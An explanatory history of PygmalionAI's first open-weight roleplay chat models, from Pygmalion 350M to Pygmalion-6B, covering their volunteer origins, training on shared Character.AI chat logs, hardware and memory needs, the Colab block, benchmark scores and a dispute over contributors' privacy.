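# The first Pygmalion chat models: from Pygmalion 350M to Pygmalion-6B

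## What were the first Pygmalion models, and who made them?

The first Pygmalion models were four language models for roleplay chat: Pygmalion 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B and 6B. PygmalionAI, a group of unpaid volunteers, released them between December 2022 and early 2023 as files that anyone could download and run. A user described a character in a few sentences and typed a message, and the model wrote the character's reply.

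All four were small even for their time, and people mainly remember the largest, Pygmalion-6B. The forum user rufus, in *I might be a bit late to the party*, recalled it as a well-known model for lewd roleplay before LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. McKeag (2023), in *How to Create an Effective TavernAI Character*, a post for a company that rents out computing power, wrote that it was still being downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a month in July 2023.

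### Base models, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads text as tokens, pieces that average about four characters in English, and gives every possible next token a probability. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probabilities depend on numbers in the model called parameters. During training, the computer compares the model's predictions with the token that actually came next in a piece of writing, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The numbers in the Pygmalion names are parameter counts, so 350M means about 350 million and 6B means about six billion.

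A base model has gone through this process on general text and has had no specialised training since. It continues whatever text it receives. Given the first line of a conversation, it may write both speakers' parts or switch to narration, because much of the text it learned from is written that way.

PygmalionAI's *Project Roadmap*, a page from December 2022, explained to beginners how to turn a language model into a chatbot. Chatbot makers take a model that researchers have released for free and fine-tune it, which the developers described as "feeding it data similar to what you want it to generate". For Pygmalion, that data was conversation and roleplay. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters in the same way as the original training, but it starts with a model that can already write English, so it needs far less text. This is why a few amateurs could attempt it.

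The roadmap also described the trade-off between model size and hardware that governed the whole project. Meta offered its OPT language model in sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The developers wrote that bigger models were better, but that the hardware needed rose from a single 6 GB graphics card to hundreds of 80 GB ones. That estimate was too high, at least for running a model. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 66B version takes up about 132 GB, which two 80 GB cards can hold. Training needs several times more memory, because the computer also has to store working values for each parameter. Either way, the largest models were beyond a hobbyist's reach, and the developers decided to collect as much good data as possible and fine-tune the biggest model they could.

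All this depended on open weights, which are model parameters that the owner publishes for others to download. PygmalionAI built its 350M model on OPT. According to PromptLayer's catalogue pages *pygmalion-1.3b* and *pygmalion-2.7b*, the 1.3B started from a Pythia model and the 2.7B from GPT-Neo. The 6B started from GPT-J. Pythia, GPT-Neo and GPT-J all came from EleutherAI, a research collective that published its weights, and PygmalionAI then published the weights of its own models.

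The models were roleplay models because of the kind of text they learned to continue. On the 6B's model card, PygmalionAI gave the layout that worked best: the character's persona (a few sentences about who the character is), the conversation so far, the user's new message, and finally the character's name followed by a colon, where the model takes over. Since the character is defined only in this text, a user could swap a wizard for a detective by typing a new description, with no further training.

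### Character.AI and its filter

Most people who wanted this kind of chat in late 2022 went to Character.AI, a website founded by two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. A public test version opened on 16 September 2022, according to Know Your Meme's timeline. The founders intended it for uses such as travel planning and language tutoring, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn startup Character.AI struggles with waifus and copyrights*, but users filled the site with fictional characters and celebrities, and many came for romance. On 5 December 2022, Bello (2022), a company employee, announced that the site was generating more than a billion words a day and that users had created over 350,000 characters. These figures come from the company's own promotional thread, but even a fraction of them would mean heavy use for a site open less than three months.

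Character.AI "soon cracked down on chats about racier topics" (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*). In a statement that PiunikaWeb quoted, it told users that pornography "will not be supported at any point in the future". The ban was still in place in January 2026, according to Android Authority's *Does Character.ai allow NSFW content?* (2026).

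Users objected to the filter. A petition for a switch to turn it off gathered more than 20,000 signatures in three months, PiunikaWeb reported. The Decoder reported that Shazeer found a protester outside his home in Palo Alto with the message "Free the waifus" (a waifu is a female anime character whom a fan treats as a sweetheart). Users also complained that the filter blocked too much. In *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with chatbots, one user reported that it sometimes deleted a scene in which the characters merely went to the bedroom together. The protest took place in 2023, after work on Pygmalion had begun, and the Reddit study is later still. They are evidence of how strongly users felt about the filter, but only indirect evidence of what motivated the first volunteers in December 2022.

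The filter was one of several things that Character.AI's users could not change, because the company ran its models on its own computers. Bello stressed that the company had trained them from scratch and owned the whole system. It published no weights, so nobody could run a copy elsewhere. The company could also replace models that users liked, as it did in a later case that 404 Media reported. One user described the new set as "lobotomized". Users often could not tell whether such a change had happened. Many of the posters in *Technically Love* blamed shorter or shallower replies on a model update or a stricter filter, and one asked whether the company had reinforced the filter that month. These posts are poor evidence that a particular change occurred, but they show people trying to infer from a character's behaviour what the company had done.

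Character.AI chats are stored on the company's servers. PygmalionAI's volunteers wrote a small browser program to copy chats from the site for use as training data, but it stopped working when the company changed its website (Gosling and Dale, 2023, *PIPPA*).

When someone runs a downloaded model on a private machine, nobody else can add a filter to it, retire it or read the chats. People who ran Pygmalion on rented or donated computers gave up some of that privacy. Users of a downloaded model also lose the protections an operator could provide. On the model card for PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-350m*, the developers disclosed that the training data included sexual material, told people to chat at their own risk and declared the model unsuitable for minors. They could do little beyond posting a warning, because they couldn't see or stop what users did with the files.

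Weiss and Sternlicht found that the most popular scenarios on Chub AI, another site for roleplay characters, were text-based child pornography. The site's founder told them that Character.AI's restrictions had spurred him to build it. Chub's own chat service ran on Meta's Llama 2, not Pygmalion, but both models were downloadable and both projects grew out of frustration with those restrictions.

### The volunteers

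Users of 4chan, an anonymous message forum, formed PygmalionAI. In the group's *Pygmalion Guide and FAQ*, first published on 21 December 2022, the members described themselves, in crude and self-mocking terms, as users of two 4chan boards who felt that other chatbot services had taken away their freedom and who joined up to make their own conversational AI. The boards were /vt/, for fans of streamers who perform as animated characters, and /g/, for technology. Each had a running thread on chatbots, where the members invited readers to contact them. The /vt/ thread was called /wAIfu/, and the code repository carried the project's early name, the /wAIfu/ Collective.

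That account is partly a joke, and the surviving text dates from an edit of July 2023. It doesn't name the services it complains about, but within days of its creation the repository held a folder for copying chats out of Character.AI, which leaves little doubt about which service the volunteers had been using. Gosling and Dale's dataset paper of August 2023 is more sober. It gives the goal as conversational models "accessible to all" and doesn't mention the filter. The two accounts are compatible, since the paper was for researchers and the guide was for the people on the boards. Gosling and Dale noted that the community contained many anime enthusiasts, and "Anime", "Fantasy" and "Action" were the most common labels on the characters whose chats its members contributed.

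The central developer used the pseudonym 11b, short for 0x000011b. His profile on Hugging Face, where the group published its models, listed one interest, "Researching dialogue models." Tear Gosling, who wrote as TearGosling, set up the page for the first model, according to the history of PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-350m* (2022). Gosling and Alpin Dale assembled the public dataset, and they thanked 11b for the program that copied the chats and for his broader contributions to the Pygmalion models. How much Dale contributed to the first four models is harder to establish.

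11b made the first entry in the code repository on 17 December 2022. Gosling opened the 350M page on 20 December, and the public guide followed a day later. On 7 January 2023, three weeks after the first entry, 11b opened the page for the largest model, PygmalionAI's *pygmalion-6b* (2023). Work probably began somewhat before the first entry, since a repository's first entry usually holds code already written.

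By 2025 the group was describing itself as a company. Its website offered subscriptions to its own hosted chat service, with models it advertised as unrestricted (PygmalionAI, 2025).

### The toolbox and the roadmap

11b described his working method in the repository notes for *11b's /wAIfu/ Toolbox* (11b, 2022). He would build a dataset, fine-tune a language model on it, play with the result to find faults, adjust the dataset to address them, and repeat. Each pass changed the data, which a group with little hardware could improve even though it could not design a better model from scratch. The weak point was evaluation. 11b logged measurements during training, but the only test of roleplay quality he described was chatting with the model and forming an opinion.

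Most of the toolbox served the first step. One set of programs fetched raw data, for example by downloading and unpacking an archive. A second set, which 11b called modules, converted each source into text in the form the model should learn. A script then joined everything into one training file, or printed sample conversations for a developer to read first. On 24 December, 11b corrected a bug that had swapped the labels on the human's and the bot's messages.

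11b acknowledged that the modules drew heavily on the research papers on LaMDA and BlenderBot 3. LaMDA was a conversational model from Google, and BlenderBot 3 was a chatbot from Meta whose developers divided conversation into separate tasks, such as searching the web, recalling what the user had said and writing the reply. Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on LaMDA before they founded Character.AI, so the volunteers were using ideas from a published predecessor of the service they wanted to escape. They could not match LaMDA's scale, since its largest version had 137 billion parameters, nearly 400 times as many as the first Pygmalion.

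One early source of training text was LIGHT, a research dataset of conversations that paid volunteers had written in the roles of characters in a fantasy adventure game. 11b's sample from it begins with a description of a castle watchtower and a line listing a soldier as present, followed by a quarrel between the soldier and a court wizard. The speaker's name comes before each line of speech, and gestures such as a sigh or a frown appear between asterisks. The 6B would use a similar layout, with the setting first and the named speakers after it. Gosling and Dale later judged LIGHT and similar collections to be good but too tied to particular settings for a model meant to play any character.

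Hardware also limited 11b. He had no graphics card with a large amount of VRAM, the card's own memory, so he could fine-tune only with ColossalAI, a free software library that reduces the memory needed for training. The library's example program for OPT could neither record training progress nor save the model partway through, so he wrote a version that did both.

This first round produced the 350M model, which the developers called a "tiny prototype". Their roadmap planned to fine-tune OPT-1.3B next, a model nearly four times the size. For that they needed more hardware, which they expected to rent online, and more high-quality data, which they hoped to get mainly from Character.AI users who would share their chats. By 25 December, 11b had added code for models trained on Character.AI conversations but built on Pythia instead of OPT, and Pythia became the base of Pygmalion 1.3B.

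## How were the four models trained, and on whose conversations?

PygmalionAI went from its 350M prototype to a model about 17 times the size in under three weeks. The table dates each model by the first entry in its Hugging Face history, and the data column covers only PygmalionAI's own fine-tuning.

| Model | Base model | First upload | Fine-tuning data | Hardware | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
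| 350M | OPT-350M | 20 December 2022 | 273 KB | One 6 GB card, under an hour | None stated |
| 1.3B | Pythia-1.3B-deduped | 25 December 2022 (probably a few days later) | 56 MB; about 11.4 million tokens read | One 24 GB card, just under 21 hours | AGPL-3.0 |
| 2.7B | GPT-Neo 2.7B, by way of ConvoGPT | 5 January 2023 | 56 MB; about 48.5 million tokens read | Four NVIDIA A40s | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |
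| 6B | GPT-J-6B, by way of ConvoGPT | 7 January 2023 | 56 MB; about 48.5 million tokens read | Four NVIDIA A40s | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M |

The date for the 1.3B is doubtful. The first upload to its page is dated 25 December but contains PygmalionAI's training logs from 26 and 27 December. Git, which records the upload history, can keep an entry's original date when someone amends it later, so the files probably went up on 27 December or soon after.

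### The 350M and the 1.3B

PygmalionAI had gathered about 50 MB of dialogue for the 350M. In early runs, the model's predictions stopped improving after 7% of the data, and the developers cut the dataset to 273 KB. At four characters per token, 273 KB is about 68,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

The size of the cut is hard to explain. Seven per cent of 50 MB is 3.5 MB, nearly 13 times what the developers kept, and training repeatedly on a very small dataset encourages a model to memorise it. But the run took less than an hour, and the developers described the result only as a stepping stone to larger models.

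GPU memory explains much of the order in which the models appeared. As a rule of thumb, ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. That comes to about 5.6 GB for the 350M, just within the 6 GB card, and about 21 GB for the 1.3B, just within a 24 GB card. The 6B needs nearly 100 GB, more than any single NVIDIA card had at the time.

The developers had planned to use OPT-1.3B next, but they started from Pythia instead. In April 2023, in the forum thread *Training dataset?*, 11b wrote that OPT "has a restrictive license" at odds with the project's ideal of freely usable models. Meta allowed people to use OPT only for non-commercial research. 11b was answering a question about future models four months after the switch, so the licence may not have been the only reason in December. But his explanation fits his release of the 1.3B model under the AGPL-3.0, a free software licence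 that permits commercial use. Meta's terms would have ruled out that licence for a model built on OPT.

PygmalionAI trained the 1.3B model for 5,440 steps on about 11.4 million tokens. Each step adjusts the parameters once, so the model processed about 2,100 tokens per step. Pythia's context window, the most text it can process at once, is 2,048 tokens, so each step probably covered one full window.

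The 56 MB of dialogue should contain about 14 million tokens, again at four characters each, so the run would have covered about 80% of the data. If the tokens averaged nearly five characters, the run made one complete pass. In either case, it repeated few conversations. The training program was a modified ColossalAI example that trains a model to predict every token, including those in the user's messages, so the 1.3B model learned to write both sides of a chat.

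PygmalionAI later replaced the 1.3B's weights with a version labelled v1.1. The published training figures could belong to either version.

### ConvoGPT and the two larger models

For the 2.7B and the 6B, PygmalionAI started from models that another group had already trained on conversation. hakurei's *convogpt-staging* offered ConvoGPT in four sizes, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all labelled "uft". The label probably stands for unsupervised fine-tuning, as it does in PygmalionAI's later *training-code* repository. In unsupervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict all of the plain text that a developer supplies. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer divides each example into a prompt and a reply, and the model learns only from its errors on the reply.

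It is unclear whose conversations hakurei used. The models' description file is only 82 bytes long, about one sentence. hakurei released the models under CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a licence first used for the image generator Stable Diffusion, which allows commercial use but forbids a list of harmful uses. PygmalionAI put the same licence on its 2.7B and 6B models, probably because it had built on hakurei's weights.

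In the second stage, PygmalionAI trained the 6B on about 48.5 million tokens over roughly 5,000 steps. PromptLayer lists the same figures for the 2.7B. Each step therefore averaged about 9,700 tokens, or a little more than one 2,048-token window on each of the four A40 cards. Each card has 48 GB of memory, and PygmalionAI used DeepSpeed, a Microsoft software library, to spread the training across them.

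The 56 MB of data is too small to hold 48.5 million tokens, since each would be barely one character long. If it holds about 14 million, the 6B went through the data about three and a half times. But the developers used the same sentence to describe the data on the cards for the 1.3B and the 6B, and they may have copied it without updating the size. If so, the 6B had more data and repeated it less.

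On either reading, the fine-tuning was tiny compared with the original training. EleutherAI trained GPT-J on 402 billion tokens, and 48.5 million is about 0.012% of that. Hakurei's stage added an unknown number of tokens. Nearly all of the model's English and general knowledge therefore came from GPT-J, and the chats mainly taught it how to roleplay.

The second stage was also quick. The names of PygmalionAI's log files show twelve starts between 5 and 7 January, only two of which produced logs larger than 1 MB. The last run began at about 03:30 UTC on 7 January, the date of the upload, so it took less than a day if the upload date is right. The file names also include the computer's name, "uft-2", which is weak evidence that the ConvoGPT group lent PygmalionAI the machine.

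### The experimental versions of the 6B

These figures probably don't describe the 6B that most people downloaded. PygmalionAI's *Commit History* lists seven numbered experiments after the first upload, citing logbook entries dated from 11 January to 3 March 2023. PygmalionAI uploaded the first two to the main branch, which people download by default, and left experiment 2 there. The developers last edited the model card before uploading either experiment, so the figure of 48.5 million tokens seems to apply only to the first version.

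Experiments 3 to 7 went onto a separate development branch. 11b planned to release the sixth and seventh in ten parts each, but he uploaded only one part of the sixth and four of the seventh. PygmalionAI's development branch still has nothing later.

PygmalionAI later built a model on Meta's LLaMA using a subset of the data from "Pygmalion-6B-v8-pt4", according to the model card copied in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *Pygmalion 7B*. If the first upload counts as version 1, "v8" is experiment 7, and "pt4" is the last part that 11b uploaded.

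The developers kept their notes on each experiment in separate logbooks on GitHub, as the forum user Henk717 pointed out. They wrote only each experiment's number and the date of its logbook entry in the history itself.

In oobabooga's thread *Latest commits yield poor results with device_map='auto'*, 11b explained one problem with the first version. As he remembered it, that version was overfit, meaning it had learned its training text too closely and gave some tokens far too high a probability. Three or four passes over a small dataset could have caused this. He believed the later versions had fixed it.

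Oobabooga, who developed a program for running language models, preferred the overfit one. He gave the same prompt to the first version, the main version and the then-current development version. The character was a computer engineer called Chiharu, and the user's last message was "Hi". The first version produced a paragraph describing her smile, her clothes and her outstretched hand. The development version produced one line and stopped. The main version went on to write both sides of the chat and got stuck in a loop, with Chiharu repeating how happy she was with her computer.

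This is weak evidence about quality, because Oobabooga used a single prompt and made the program always choose the most probable token, which makes loops more likely. 11b disputed that the newer versions were worse. He wrote that some users wanted short replies like those in a messaging app, and that the model wrote short replies here because the example messages in the prompt were short. He conceded that longer examples did not yet lengthen the replies as reliably as he wanted. He also said he kept every version public because users often disagreed about whether a new one was an improvement.

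### Chats from Character.AI

Much of the conversation data came from Character.AI users. They saved their chats as files with 11b's userscript (a browser program), uploaded them to a separate site, and chose whether PygmalionAI could publish them or only use them for training.

In *Training data*, a guide from 11 January 2023, volunteers asked for "anything that looks like you'd want the models to spew out". Besides Character.AI chats, they suggested anime subtitles and the scripts of visual novels, which are story games told mostly through dialogue. They warned that many subtitle files are useless for training because they do not name the speakers. It is not known whether the models were trained on any subtitles or scripts.

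The chats suited the project because each came with information about the character, and Pygmalion's input also combined a persona with dialogue. Besides the messages, a file could include the character's description, opening greeting and sample conversations. Contributors had not necessarily written the characters, so some files probably included work by other people who had no say in the upload.

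Gosling and Dale counted 25,940 conversations with 1,254 personas in PIPPA, the public part of the logs that contributors sent. That is about 21 conversations per persona. They also gave a total of 1,049,015, which they called "dialogue sessions" in one place and messages in another. This must be the number of messages, since 25,940 conversations averaging 40.41 turns come to almost exactly that total.

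The median conversation had 10 turns, so the shorter half of the collection holds at most about 12% of the messages. The longest conversation had 11,491 turns, more than 1% of all the messages in PIPPA. A model trained on such a collection without adjustment learns mostly from a minority of very long chats.

PIPPA differs from the 6B's training data. It leaves out the logs that contributors kept private, which PygmalionAI also used for training. It also includes chats that arrived too late for the first version. One sample record that Gosling and Dale printed was submitted on 27 January 2023, almost three weeks after the first upload. In a later announcement, *Introducing Pygmalion-2*, PygmalionAI wrote that it had selected only the PIPPA logs submitted before Pygmalion-6B's release, to reuse the logs that the 6B had been trained on.

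On the model cards, PygmalionAI described part of the 56 MB as "partially machine-generated". In a Character.AI chat, a person writes one side and the company's model writes the other. Gosling and Dale found that the characters' messages were generally longer than the users', so most of the words in PIPPA probably came from Character.AI's model.

Training one model on another's output is a form of distillation. PygmalionAI had no access to the weights of Character.AI's model, but it had many examples of the lines that model wrote for its characters, and it trained Pygmalion to predict them. Users had also filtered the replies to some extent, since the site let them discard a reply and ask for another.

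The models probably learned faults from their training data too. The 1.3B model sometimes got stuck repeating phrases or whole sentences, and the developers believed this came from the data. The source of Pygmalion's sexual material is less clear. Character.AI's filter blocked explicit replies, so the characters' side of the logs should contain little of it, apart from chats that predated the crackdown or got past the filter. The material more likely came from contributors' own messages and the other data sources.

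### The dispute over the data

Other developers wanted these chats too. In April 2023 sweetamino asked for the training data to fine-tune RWKV, another open model. Hugging Face's *11b's activity* lists at least three threads with similar requests. Gosling answered that the team would release a portion. A user called RazielAU objected that the team seemed to be keeping the data to itself to prevent competing models.

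RazielAU also had a practical complaint. Better base models than GPT-J were now available, including LLaMA, but nobody outside the project had the data to train them for roleplay, so users had to choose between a good language model and one trained for roleplay.

Gosling replied that "a portion" meant the chats whose contributors had agreed to publication. There were more of these than private ones, and Gosling thought they would be enough to train another model. Their publication was delayed because personal information might have slipped into them.

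Another user, Merry, then pointed out that the upload site preselected the public option, and reported publishing a roleplay by mistake. Merry suspected that many others had not read the terms, and suggested making private use the default. Merry also mentioned two earlier chat models built on GPT-J, c1-6B and convo-6B, whose makers had withdrawn them over privacy concerns.

11b agreed that many people had probably made the same mistake. He also admitted that his userscript had missed some of the usernames, display names, email addresses and similar details he had promised contributors it removed. Several people had asked him to take their chats out of the public set. He refused to publish the data as it stood, because "there's no going back from that" if it harmed someone.

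11b had tried automatic redaction, but strict rules damaged the text too much for training and looser ones let personal details through. He wrote that he was doing this work unpaid in his spare time while companies charged customers to use the group's models.

One user, dissatisfied with the reply, compared the team to people "sitting on an oilfield" who could not use it themselves and refused to let anyone else do so. The user suggested donating or selling the data to an organisation that could train newer models. 11b answered that he had already given the data to 11 people who said they would use it to train and release models, but that none had released anything, and then closed the thread.

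This weakens the charge that he wanted to prevent competition, but it raises a privacy question. He did not say whether those 11 people received only the public logs, or whether he had removed the remaining personal details first. If he left those details in, people outside the team already had the information he was trying to keep off the internet.

PygmalionAI released PIPPA in August 2023, about four months later. This answered most of the hoarding complaint, because anyone could now download more than a million messages and train a rival model on them. Nobody could use it to recreate Pygmalion-6B's training set, though, because it left out the private logs and the project's other sources. The release also came late, since stronger base models that could have been trained on such data were already available, as RazielAU had complained.

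Gosling and Dale answered the privacy complaint less convincingly. They reported that they had scanned the public logs and removed or altered personal information, but warned that some might remain and that nobody had checked every log. They also called the redaction a moral choice and "not obligatory" for chats submitted to the public set. This is hard to reconcile with 11b's account that he had promised redaction to everyone who used his script.

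Gosling and Dale wrote that PIPPA contained only logs whose users had "explicitly granted permission" for public distribution, yet they also described an opt-out process. Under the default that Merry described, a contributor who never changed the setting would have counted as agreeing. Gosling and Dale did not describe asking contributors to confirm their choice before the release, so PIPPA may well include chats from people who, like Merry, had never meant to publish them.

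## How did people run the models, and how well did they work?

PygmalionAI's model card for the 6B gave a layout for the input. Suppose a user invents Wren, who runs a bakery that opens at midnight. The first line starts with "Wren's Persona:" and describes her in a few sentences as dry, patient and proud of her rye bread. The second line contains only `<START>`, which separates the description from the conversation. The messages so far come next, each starting with the speaker's name, or "You:" for the user. The user's newest message might ask Wren what has just come out of the oven. The last line contains only "Wren:".

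The model writes Wren's reply after the colon. The program adds it to the conversation and sends the whole text again, with the user's next message at the end. PygmalionAI recommended the same layout for the 1.3B model, but with a blank line in place of the marker.

A user could also put sample conversations at the top of the history to show how the character talks. This works because a language model continues the patterns in its input. If Wren's sample lines are short and sarcastic, another short, sarcastic line becomes more likely, even if sarcasm isn't listed in the persona. 11b had pointed to the same effect when he blamed short replies on short examples. PygmalionAI advised placing the samples at the beginning so that the model would not treat them as events in the current chat.

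### Why characters forgot things

The models kept no record of the conversation between replies. They had only the text that the program sent them each time, and the context window limited its length. GPT-J, the base of Pygmalion-6B, has a window of 2,048 tokens, according to EleutherAI's *GPT-J 6B*. The persona, the conversation and the new reply all had to fit in that window.

If Wren's persona takes 300 tokens and the program reserves 200 for her reply, 1,548 remain for the conversation. That is enough for 38 messages of 40 tokens each, or 19 from each side. If Wren's messages average 150 tokens and the user's average 40, only eight exchanges fit.

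After that, the program has to leave out some text. On the card for a later model, PygmalionAI's *metharme 7b*, the developers recommended a sliding window, in which the program drops the oldest messages but always keeps the opening description. The input would then still say that Wren is a baker, but it would lose a name that the user had mentioned only in the first message. The user could keep the name by adding it to Wren's persona, which would make every later input a few tokens longer.

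Some users had far fewer than 2,048 tokens. The developers' own chat screen, PygmalionAI's *gradio ui*, set a limit of 768 tokens when it ran the model through the program KoboldAI, with no slider to change it. If that limit also had to cover the reply, which was up to 196 tokens by default, Wren's prompt would have room for six 40-token messages.

### Memory requirements

The July 2023 edition of PygmalionAI's guide listed the memory each model needed at full context length, without compression. The second column below is calculated at two bytes per parameter.

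| Model | Size of the parameters | VRAM needed | Ordinary memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.7 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 1.3B | 2.6 GB | 6 GB | 4 GB |
| 2.7B | 5.4 GB | 10 GB | 12 GB |
| 6B | 12.1 GB | 16 GB | 12 GB |

The 6B's 16 GB figure follows from what the program has to keep in memory. GPT-J has 6.05 billion parameters, which take up 12.1 GB. The program also stores intermediate results for every token in the window so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new token. In GPT-J these are two lists of 4,096 numbers in each of 28 layers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 0.46 MB per token, or 0.94 GB for a full window. The total is 13 GB before any temporary calculations, which is too much for a 12 GB card, and the next common size was 16 GB.

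Few home computers had such a card in early 2023, so compression mattered. The 8-bit form stores each parameter as a rounded value in one byte instead of two, which halves the 6B's parameters to about 6 GB. A compressed copy of the base model, hivemind's *gpt-j-6B-8bit*, came to 6.18 GB. The rounding slightly changes the model's predictions. It does not shrink the intermediate results, so a full-length chat would still need about 7 GB, which might just fit on an 8 GB card and would fit comfortably on a 10 GB one.

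4-bit compression halves the size of the parameters again, to about 3 GB. In March 2023 the 4-bit mode in Oobabooga's *Text generation web UI* (2022), one of the main programs for running the 6B, worked only with LLaMA and OPT models, so Pygmalion's users had to wait. A later community list of resources, *Helpful Links*, included 4-bit copies of the 6B. It also linked to a guide for running Pygmalion without a graphics card, in 4 to 8 GB of ordinary memory.

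### Front ends and back ends

Anyone running a model needed a back end, the program that loads the parameters and produces text, and a front end, the screen for typing messages. PygmalionAI first provided both through a notebook, a web page of code that a user runs step by step. The notebook loaded the model and opened a chat screen built with Gradio, a software library for making simple web pages.

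The developers designed this screen with Character.AI's users in mind. A hint described the persona box as Character.AI's "description + definitions in one box". Other boxes took a greeting, a scenario and sample dialogue. The character's first message was the greeting the user had written, word for word. Buttons let the user regenerate a reply or undo the last exchange.

Some people also brought their old chats with them. A 4chan user had written a script to convert saved Character.AI conversations for use with Pygmalion. Those files had a placeholder wherever the saving program had removed a name, so the developers made their interface replace it with the user's chosen name.

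Other programs soon offered more features. KoboldAI was a back end that could run many open models. According to PygmalionAI's upload history, 11b changed the settings of Pygmalion-6B on 11 January 2023, four days after its first upload, so that KoboldAI would open it in chat mode. TavernAI had more elaborate character files, but it was only a front end and needed KoboldAI or Oobabooga's program to run the model.

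Oobabooga's program did both jobs. It had a chat mode styled after Character.AI and could read TavernAI's character files. It could also split a large model between the graphics card, ordinary memory and the disk, which is slower but lets the model run on a card with less memory. Oobabooga credited PygmalionAI's interface for the code that stopped replies early in chat mode. Such code can end a reply when the user's label appears, so that the model doesn't write the user's side as well.

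People without a suitable graphics card could use someone else's. By July 2023 PygmalionAI was recommending Agnaistic, a chat website that required no registration, as the easiest option. Agnaistic ran Pygmalion-6B on the Kobold Horde, a network of volunteers who let strangers use their graphics cards. PygmalionAI said that chats would stay anonymous. A volunteer's computer still had to receive the persona and recent messages to generate a reply, but it did not receive the user's identity unless the user had typed it into the chat.

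### The Colab block

Another free option was Google Colab, a service that runs notebooks on Google's computers. In *Pygmalion Guide*, the PygmalionAI developer Alpin recommended it for phones and low- to mid-range PCs, and listed four notebooks that worked there. Colab had usage quotas, and Alpin warned that it would show a captcha if the user left the page inactive for more than 20 minutes.

Google then blocked the project by name on Colab. PygmalionAI announced that "any mention" of the word "PygmalionAI" was banned, and it replaced its own notebook with an apology saying that Colab's crackdown had forced the developers to take it offline "for a while". Other people's notebooks also stopped working if their code contained the name. Users got around this by running copies of the model under other names, and the main notebooks were using such copies when *Helpful Links* described the block.

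Neither notice has a date. The block must have come after 11 January 2023, when the developers linked the notebook from the 6B model's card, and it was probably in place by 5 July, when their guide no longer listed Colab as a way to run the models.

Pygmalion's users attributed the block to the load on Google's hardware. Google's general policy fits that explanation. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Google warns that it often cuts off free users who generate content through a separate web page instead of working in the notebook. It calls these uses "popular and impressive" but too demanding for a free service meant to help people program. The page does not mention Pygmalion, though, and has changed since 2023. The policy also doesn't explain Google's choice of target, since a renamed copy of the 6B used exactly as much computing power as the original.

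### Benchmark scores

PygmalionAI published no test results when it released the four models. The available scores come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, for which Hugging Face ran the same tests on many downloadable models. In late 2023, an automated account posted the 6B's results on the model's Hugging Face page, in *Adding Evaluation Results*, and made similar posts for the 1.3B, the 2.7B and GPT-J. Hugging Face also tested a copy of the 6B that another user had uploaded.

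| Test | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6B | Copy of the 6B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 28.07 | 32.76 | 40.53 | 40.53 | 41.38 |
| HellaSwag (how an everyday scene continues) | 46.96 | 54.13 | 67.47 | 67.47 | 67.54 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 24.12 | 23.28 | 25.73 | 25.73 | 26.78 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 37.64 | 37.17 | 32.53 | 32.53 | 35.96 |
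| Winogrande (which of two things a sentence refers to) | 50.04 | 56.51 | 62.51 | 62.67 | 65.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.05 | 1.14 | 1.82 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic about a passage) | 6.65 | 8.41 | 23.75 | 5.56 | 4.62 |
| Published average | 27.64 | 30.32 | 36.37 | 33.66 | 34.87 |
| Average without DROP | 31.1 | 34.0 | 38.5 | 38.3 | 39.9 |

None of the Pygmalion models did well on exam questions. All three scored close to 25 on MMLU, about what guessing would score with four options per question. On GSM8K, the 6B solved about 27 of 1,319 problems, and the smaller models solved none. The base model, GPT-J, did not do meaningfully better on either test, so fine-tuning had not destroyed an existing ability.

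The larger models did clearly better on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. It is probably the closest of these tests to roleplay, though still not very close. The 6B scored 20 points more than the 1.3B and almost exactly as much as GPT-J. On Winogrande, where guessing scores 50, the 1.3B was at chance. The 6B was well above it but had lost about 3.5 points compared with GPT-J.

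Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's published benchmark average from 34.87 to 36.37, but the gain comes entirely from DROP. Without DROP, Pygmalion-6B averages 1.4 points below GPT-J.

The copy's DROP score of 5.56 is hard to believe, because the copy matched the original to two decimal places on ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA. Their scores differ only on the three tests that Hugging Face had added to the leaderboard later. This suggests that the models were practically the same and that something differed between the two runs of the newer tests.

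Hugging Face also found that its DROP scoring was faulty, as it explained in *Open LLM Leaderboard*. If a model correctly answered "10" and then started a new line, the scoring program failed to recognise the number and could mark the answer wrong. The program also ended each answer at the first full stop, so it cut 12.25 down to 12. Models that began inventing another question after their answer lost marks for the extra words. Most models scored below 10. Hugging Face removed the test rather than rerun more than half of the examples to correct the scores. These faults don't explain why near-identical models got such different results, but small differences in how an answer ended could greatly change its score.

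Even reliable scores on these tests would be weak evidence of roleplay quality. In September 2023, when it released its Pygmalion-2 models, PygmalionAI reported that benchmark results had not matched quality in its internal tests with people, and that some versions with better benchmark scores had turned out worse. The developers suggested that existing tests were not designed for roleplay and that their models depended on a particular input format. They published no figures from the human tests, which covered later models. Still, the explanation applies at least as well to the 6B, because training on chats was unlikely to improve its school mathematics.

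Direct comparisons of the models' writing are scarce. Runpod, a company that rents out computing power, gave the 6B and PygmalionAI's two later 7B models a scene with a detective. It found the 6B's replies "cautious and rather uncreative", although they tried to move the story forward. Only the 7B models invented a victim for the detective to investigate. The comparison is one reader's impression, since Runpod printed only a few replies and was showing customers how to run the 7B models on its machines.

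### Faults and warnings

The only fault PygmalionAI listed for the 1.3B was repetition, which the team planned to address by adjusting the training data in later versions. For the 2.7B and the 6B, the developers wrote that they hadn't "played around with the model enough" to list any problems, and asked for feedback. That sentence was still on both model cards when Hugging Face posted its scores in late 2023. By then, users had been reporting problems for months. One of them, Oobabooga, had tested the main version of the 6B, and the test ended in a loop.

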